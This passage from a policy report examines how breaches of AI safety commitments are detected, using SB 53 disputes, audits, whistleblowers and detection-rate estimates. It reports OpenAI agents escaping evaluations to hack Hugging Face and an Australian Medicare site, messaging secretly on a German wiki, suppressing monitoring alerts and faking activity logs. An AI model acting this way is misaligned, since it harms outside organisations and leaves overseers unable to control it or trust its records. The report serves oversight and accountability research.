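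*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the required safeguards. The group said this violated SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said proxy tests and its own experts had found no such ability in the model.

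OpenAI had already explained this reading in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also acknowledged two facts that helped its critics: it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and its monitoring of internal use was not adequate to prevent the harm the safeguards were meant to address, because the monitoring happened after the event.

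Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first on tests of autonomous work. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, which it had no robust way to measure, it relied on indirect tests that hadn't shown the ability. Treating autonomy the way it treated hacking might have triggered the safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI could fairly answer that treating every unmeasured ability as present would make any threshold meaningless.

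The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The dispute resurfaced in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after working independently for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. The July agents used later models, so their behaviour doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

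### When nobody can read the promise

A breach is even harder to establish if the promise has no public text. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) access to models before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

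Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Other people at AI companies worried about leaked trade secrets and slower releases.

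The newsletter first treated the reports as evidence of broken commitments. Commenters then pointed out that nobody had published the agreement. One thought the companies had probably made some kind of verbal promise and violated its spirit, since none of them had denied it when Politico asked. Another suspected they had agreed to nothing more specific than a discussion at the summit. The Center for AI Safety revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

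Reporters could find out which companies had shared their models, but not whether the others had broken a promise. It is unclear from Sunak's sentence which models the agreement covered, how early the institute should get them or whether a company could decline. The practice did develop at least at OpenAI, which was giving the institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2026.

Published promises can have some of the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every provider scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many relied on subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Even more detailed wording leaves room for argument. In July 2026, Johnston thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models that hacked Hugging Face at its Critical level. But he conceded that OpenAI could dispute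 this, because one test for that level is whether a model can exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

### What comparing public documents can find

The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them on a site called Watchtower. Its staff compare what a company promised with what it released, and ask the company to explain any mismatch. AI Lab Watch found the xAI case in a similar way, and journalists questioned the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro because a document Google had promised was missing. Outsiders uncovered all five disclosure cases by comparing public documents with one another or with a product on sale.

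This method takes few resources and can work within days, but it can detect only contradictions that a developer has left in public. None of the five cases began with an outsider discovering a false test score. False scores may be rare, since employees would probably know about them and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Or they may be common but undetected, and the five cases are not enough to tell which.

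The method also makes candour risky. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's own account of its weak autonomy tests and incomplete monitoring, and xAI's own documents contained the score that contradicted its policy. Vaguer reports would have given critics less to use. Judging developers by how many contradictions outsiders find could therefore reward those that disclose least.

An investigator with legal powers can ask for records that a company hasn't published. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control while missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times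 during testing, a number nobody could have worked out by comparing system cards.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says it doesn't have the full record and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem. If the allegations are true, even a state attorney general with subpoena powers can struggle to find out what happened in a developer's own tests.

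## Who notices breaches, and how many go unnoticed?

The five disclosure disputes surfaced because somebody compared the right documents at the right time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic search. The researchers turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for answers in what the 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, had published by the end of that year.

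A company earned a point if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 percent of them. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, some of which are as broad as "protecting children".

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The average was about 52 percent. Companies averaged just 34 percent on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

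The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, but only 17 percent fits the company scores they report. Three questions covered weight security, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and Amazon and Google must have earned one each, which adds up to eight points, or 17 percent.

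A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories hardly develop models.

A high score can also overstate a company's compliance. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company that described its safeguards well and then switched them off would have kept its points. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something contradictory. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that generated neither got full marks.

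The scores therefore can't be converted into a breach rate or a detection probability, but they do show how little evidence outsiders have. For 11 of the 16 companies, the researchers found no published evidence about weight security that anyone could compare with what the company was doing.

### How long OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare chance to see how a developer finds out that its safeguards have failed. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise, but a developer can't report that its agents have escaped if it doesn't know. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an article on the company's longer technical report.

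| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents | Leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Security staff fixed some flaws, and evaluations resumed |
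| From 11 July | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and investigating |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It made a public statement on 21 July |

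Hugging Face could not see OpenAI's systems, yet it found the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED. OpenAI had been much better placed to notice the problem early. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers and 22 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

OpenAI's instruments picked up the problem, but detection also requires that someone able to respond learns of it. Here the information either didn't reach the right people or didn't worry them enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But alerts look clearer in hindsight, and the staff on call in June didn't know what would happen next. More instruments might not have helped them unless someone had also connected the June alert with what another team had seen in May.

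There are two accounts of how OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In its written account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that the resulting investigation linked the agents to the attack the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the other account, reconstructed from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. The California Attorney General's complaint is harsher, attributing to OpenAI the claim that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about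 the attack.

Most of this can be reconciled. OpenAI could have learned from the alert on 19 July that something was wrong inside its own network, and from the conversation on 20 July where else the agents had been. The complaint's version is harder to reconcile with the alert. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. That fits either account, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly by 19 July.

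The difference matters for estimating p. If OpenAI could have made the connection from its own monitoring, it would probably have caught a similar attack even if the victim never noticed. If it needed Hugging Face's reply, a similar attack on a less watchful company might have gone undetected.

The outside investigation can't settle the question. Mission Local reported that OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examine the incident but limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period ended six days before the alert. The researchers also agreed not to judge how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated.

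### Two cases that stayed hidden for longer

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in the government noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament:

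- **19 June:** the agent got into the website, by Australian time.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, after a review covering billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
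- **15 September:** they confirmed that the website had the flaw OpenAI described.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI's email. The public found out on 24 September. Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The parliamentary documents date it to June, which fits the delay of "nearly three months" reported in Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

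The Australian government learned of the intrusion after 83 days. OpenAI may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days, but for at least the last 29 it knew and hadn't told the government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, and a duty to report promptly would have shortened the second.

The damage was small. The government said the agent hadn't accessed personal information, and a minister said what it did obtain was not particularly sensitive. If it had taken patients' records, Australia would have had little chance of containing the harm after 83 days. Albanese announced an inquiry into, among other things, why the country's own security agencies had missed the intrusion.

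In the other case, some of the people affected noticed quickly, but the public didn't hear who was responsible. OpenAI's agents spent about two months in 2026 using a mostly dormant German programming wiki to share messages. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective later connected the activity to OpenAI, partly because about half the accounts had names referring to the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

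Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and it didn't disclose when it had learned of the incident. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether there were other cases like it, and according to one of them, the company refused to answer.

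Companies found more cases once they searched their old records. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five AI companies, cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible incidents. These numbers come from plaintiffs and cover a wide range of events in which models acted without human direction. A rising count can also reflect a more thorough search as well as worse behaviour, since a developer that never reviews its logs will record fewer incidents than one that does.

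The logs and alarms may also become less reliable. In October 2026, OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's complaint, as reported by Boone. OpenAI also found that its Astra model's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

### What the authorities did

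SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack wasn't one. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers hadn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

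Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how an attack on another company could fall outside the law. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury, which didn't happen here. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. Even then, two further conditions apply:

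- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- It must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't set out to provoke a real attack. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. METR later reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The risk of catastrophe is still the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

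New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the purpose of reporting backwards, because officials often need a report before they can judge whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer doesn't have to report an incident that it decides falls short of the threshold. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since called for a stronger version of the law.

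State attorneys general could also demand information by subpoena. Alabama's sent one to OpenAI in late August. California's Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena about five weeks after Alabama's, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoenas came after OpenAI had voluntarily published a technical report, so investigators already knew about the attack but still had to find out what OpenAI had left out.

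Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November relies on two older laws, according to the title page of the complaint. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

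The same suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

If the figure is right, it includes only losses of control that OpenAI had noticed and was willing to count. It isn't a count of breaches, because a brief escape during a test may not break any promise. Calculating a rate from it would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control.

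### How many breaches does nobody see?

Economists have tried to measure hidden misconduct in other industries. The best-known estimate for corporate fraud comes from *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. The paper uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and those auditors, along with investors and journalists, had good reason to examine the clients' accounts closely.

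The economists compared how often fraud was exposed at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose extra scrutiny from new auditors exposed fraud at 9 percent of the former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 3 percent of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny exposed a third of the frauds, or fewer if the new auditors missed some.

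Those percentages are invented, but a detection rate of a third is close to the economists' estimate that about two in three corporate frauds go undetected. They also estimated that around 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 14 percent). The method fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. In that case, some of the extra fraud would reflect worse conduct, and ordinary scrutiny would catch a larger share of fraud than estimated. The economists argue that the clients weren't unusual in this respect.

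In an earlier study of alleged frauds at large American companies, the same economists found that official watchdogs weren't the main source of discoveries. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

Price-fixing cartels are another useful comparison because their members try to leave no public trace. In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied 184 American cartels that federal prosecutors had charged. They used when the cartels began and how long they lasted to estimate that the chance of discovery was between 13 and 17 percent a year. If cartels last seven years on average before investigators catch them, for example, the chance of discovery is about one in seven each year. The estimate is best read as an upper limit because the sample contained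 only cartels that prosecutors eventually found.

At a detection rate of 15 percent a year, investigators have about an 8 percent chance of finding a cartel within six months and a 56 percent chance within five years. In Gan's example of an AI pause, deterring a breach required a 32 percent chance of detection within 12 months. If a secret breach of the pause were as hard to find as a cartel, the chance would be 15 percent, about half of what deterrence required.

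Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for AI safety commitments, and applying the fraud figure directly would be little better than a guess. Journalists and watchdogs follow the few leading AI developers very closely, which should raise the chance of detection. But public companies have to publish audited accounts, and no equivalent exists for training runs.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

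Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and in principle it works for breaches too. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another batch and see how many are already marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught.

Suppose two watchdogs separately look for broken AI commitments over the same year. One finds 10 breaches and the other finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second watchdog has found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that it catches about 40 percent of all breaches. If its 8 cases are 40 percent of the total, there were 20 breaches:

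10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the watchdogs found 14 different breaches (10 + 8 − 4), so the estimate implies that both missed 6. With such short lists, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists shared 3 cases, the estimated total would be about 27, and with 5 it would be 16.

In 2014, the economist Peter Ormosi applied this kind of method to European cartels, treating companies that regulators caught more than once like the marked fish. He estimated that regulators catch fewer than a fifth of the companies in cartels.

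The simple formula assumes that the two watchdogs work independently and that every breach is equally easy to find. The first assumption fails if the watchdogs read each other's work. If the second watchdog had taken some of its 8 cases from the first one's list, the overlap might be 7 instead of 4. The formula would then give a total of about 11, the same number the watchdogs would have found between them, and it would seem that no breaches had gone unnoticed.

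Hidden breaches break the second assumption, and they are the more serious problem for AI. The formula can estimate how many visible breaches both watchdogs missed, but it can't account for breaches that neither could have found. Suppose the 20 breaches in the example all left some trace in public documents, but developers committed another 30 inside their own data centres, where neither watchdog could look. Both lists would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 50, and the number of unseen breaches would be 36 instead of 6.

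The formula can also overestimate the total. If one watchdog looked only for missing safety reports and the other only for stolen weights, their lists would hardly overlap. With one case in common, the formula would give a total of 80, which could be far too high. This error is less likely with the existing AI watchdogs because they mostly compare the same public documents.

A better pair of lists would come from people who see the same events from different sides. For agents that hack other organisations, developers could compile one list by searching their own logs, and organisations could compile the other by checking their own servers. The Hugging Face attack would be on both lists, but the Medicare intrusion would be only on OpenAI's because Australia didn't find it. Neither list would help with skipped evaluations or secret training runs, which have no outside victim to notice them.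 The comparison would also require each developer to hand over a full list of the incidents it knows about, which California accuses OpenAI of refusing to do.

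## What would raise the chance of detection?

A false report is easier to catch when someone else has reported the same facts. Tax authorities depend on this when they compare the wage an employer reports with the wage the worker reports.

### Reports from a third party

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference the second report makes. Tax officials thoroughly audited half of a sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

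NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts evasion at between 0.2 and 0.9 percent for income that a third party also reported and roughly 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income made up about 5 percent of the total but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that the audits found. The threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

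Nobody randomly chose which income third parties would report, so part of the gap may exist because cash earnings are easier to hide for other reasons. Auditors probably also missed some cash, which would make the true gap wider. Third-party reporting also needs a third party with no interest in helping the taxpayer. Employers mostly qualify, because they can deduct wages from taxable profits, so understating wages would lose them money.

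For AI, the closest equivalent to an employer is a cloud provider, which could tell a regulator how many chips each large customer used and for how long. By the estimate used earlier, 16,000 H100 chips running for 90 days can carry out about 10^26 operations. A developer that rented that many chips for that long and declared a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations would have to account for the other 60 percent. It might have used them for failed experiments or to serve customers, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a false declaration.

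Chip sellers could report who bought their chips, though not what the buyers do with them. These reports would mainly help inspectors decide where to use the chip and power monitoring described earlier.

Outside testers could send their results to a regulator and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not leave a bad result out of its safety report without the regulator noticing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can currently heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. But unless the law required the tests, a developer that knew its testers would report to the regulator might hire fewer of them or ask them easier questions.

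The AI industry has fewer independent third parties than the Danish labour market. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, so it would often be reporting on itself. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so all three have a reason to protect companies that buy their computing. Regular usage reports would also reveal when a developer was preparing a large new model, which competitors would like to know. Small developers would lose the least, since the cloud provider would do the paperwork and a sensible rule would cover only very large computing jobs.

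### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Third parties do not automatically learn whether a developer has switched on a promised safeguard or finished a promised evaluation. Someone has to check, and an inspector paid by the developer may report what the developer wants to hear.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have had to hire private auditors since 1996 to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years running and could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and plant managers said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost.

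Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system at a random half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
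- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut that share by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

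Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate readings had consequences. If the regulator had ignored the readings, more honest auditing might not have made the air any cleaner.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. A plant could offset the effect of a higher fee with a bribe, and repeat visits would do little if auditors still won business by being lenient. Rotating auditors is a popular reform, but the old three-year limit on working for the same client hadn't kept these auditors honest.

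Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety. An engineer can return ten days later and measure the same chemical at the same pipe, while two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's test of a dangerous ability was thorough.

### An example of random inspection

An AI auditor will rarely have time to test everything. Suppose a developer has promised 20 security controls and one of them doesn't work. The auditor picks 8 of the 20 at random and recognises a broken control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding the fault is

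8/20 × 0.8 = 32 percent

If the auditor returns twice and makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance over all three audits is

1 − 0.68³ ≈ 69 percent

With one audit a year, it takes three years to reach a 69 percent chance of detection, which would be far too slow to prevent a theft of model weights. Checking all 20 controls would give an 80 percent chance on the first audit, but would take two and a half times as much work.

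The calculation assumes that the developer can't predict the auditor's choice. If the developer learned the list a week ahead, it could repair the control for the visit and switch it off afterwards. The calculation also assumes that an auditor who misses the fault once might still recognise it next time. If there is a 20 percent chance that the fault is disguised well enough to fool every auditor, the chance of detecting it over three audits falls to 63 percent.

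Conflicts of interest lower the chance of detection more. If an auditor hopes for another contract and reports only half of the faults it finds, it has a 16 percent chance of exposing this one in a single audit and a 41 percent chance over three.

False alarms limit how harshly a regulator can respond to a failed check. If each working control has a 5 percent chance of failing its check by mistake, a developer that has kept every promise has a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm per audit. Over three audits the chance is 71 percent, slightly more than the chance of catching the real fault in the first developer. A regulator that fined developers on the first bad result would often punish those that had kept their promises, so it needs the time and staff to repeat the check.

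### What AI auditors are allowed to see

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of leading developers. According to The Decoder, AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit.

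| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, plus limited private information about it | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | More of the systems' workings, unredacted internal documents and staff from several departments | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The inside of the models and any other area of concern | No |
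| AAL-4 | Continuous | All systems, chips and management, using methods that can expose active deception | No |

The two levels of audit within reach can uncover honest mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues say they are less likely to uncover deliberate deception. Audits could therefore make a forgotten safeguard more likely to be detected quite soon, but they could do much less to expose a developer that is hiding something.

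The paper's survey of practice in December 2025 found that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. Contracts were private, companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back, and system cards sometimes didn't name the evaluators. The paper cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Several METR employees co-wrote the paper. METR's later review of the Hugging Face attack was narrower because of the terms METR had agreed with OpenAI.

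An accurate audit can also mislead. An auditor may approve a company's main product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or approve settings that an engineer changes the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. Even then, auditors will have difficulty keeping up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

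Giving auditors deeper access exposes more of a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages through another company's software, and an auditor holding confidential files would be another outside company that an intruder could target.

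SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. In early December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

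As described, this is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, since each company hires its own auditor. It may still be better than no audit, because these companies attract much more public attention than a textile factory. But it lacks the features that Duflo and colleagues added: an outsider who assigns the auditor, a fee that the client doesn't control and a second team that repeats some of the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair.

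Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body modelled on the one that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. But the pool of experts is small, and long waiting periods would leave a regulator with few people to hire. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists 13 authors and five advisers. One author has since joined Anthropic, one adviser OpenAI, and another author now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly.

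Another objection to audits is their cost. Only careful developers pay for voluntary audits, but a compulsory audit lasting months would burden a company with 50 employees more than it would Google. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by recommending AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art. Gallagher's objection is that an audit achieves little if the company wrote itself an undemanding standard.

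### Employees who report breaches

Employees may know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of alleged corporate frauds, employees exposed more cases than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. The study also has evidence on rewards. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The government pays for a great deal of health care, so employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds in the study and 14 percent of the frauds in other industries.

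Health-care fraud may be easier for staff to recognise, so rewards might not explain the whole difference. The study has clearer evidence that employees suffer for speaking up. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Insiders add more to the detection probability when more of them know about a breach. If 30 employees know and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 45 percent. Doubling each person's chance of reporting to 4 percent raises the total to 71 percent. If only five people know, the same change raises it from 10 to 18 percent. Better protection for whistleblowers therefore helps most with breaches that involve many staff, such as a large undeclared training run.

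SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a hidden training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. Contractors do some of the testing, but SB 53 doesn't protect them.

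SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and its small penalty would make one hard to fund. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, but only in cases where these exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so the SEC's formula would pay nothing. Without that threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, and a senior AI researcher could easily lose that much in salary and shares.

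Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive doesn't require rewards for whistleblowers, though the EU's fines could pay for large ones. A tenth of a €300 million fine, for example, is €30 million. Many of the researchers best placed to notice a breach work in the United States, where European protection against dismissal may not help them much.

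A federal bill would close some of these gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors throughout the country. It would protect reports about serious public dangers, even where no law had been broken, and about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay, but the bill offers no rewards for reporting.

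Encouraging insiders to report has drawbacks too. Some will be mistaken or have a grievance against a manager, and larger rewards would attract more weak claims for officials to sort through. Reports can also contain trade secrets, though a confidential channel to a regulator exposes fewer of them than a leak to a newspaper.

### Reporting incidents, and extending SB 53

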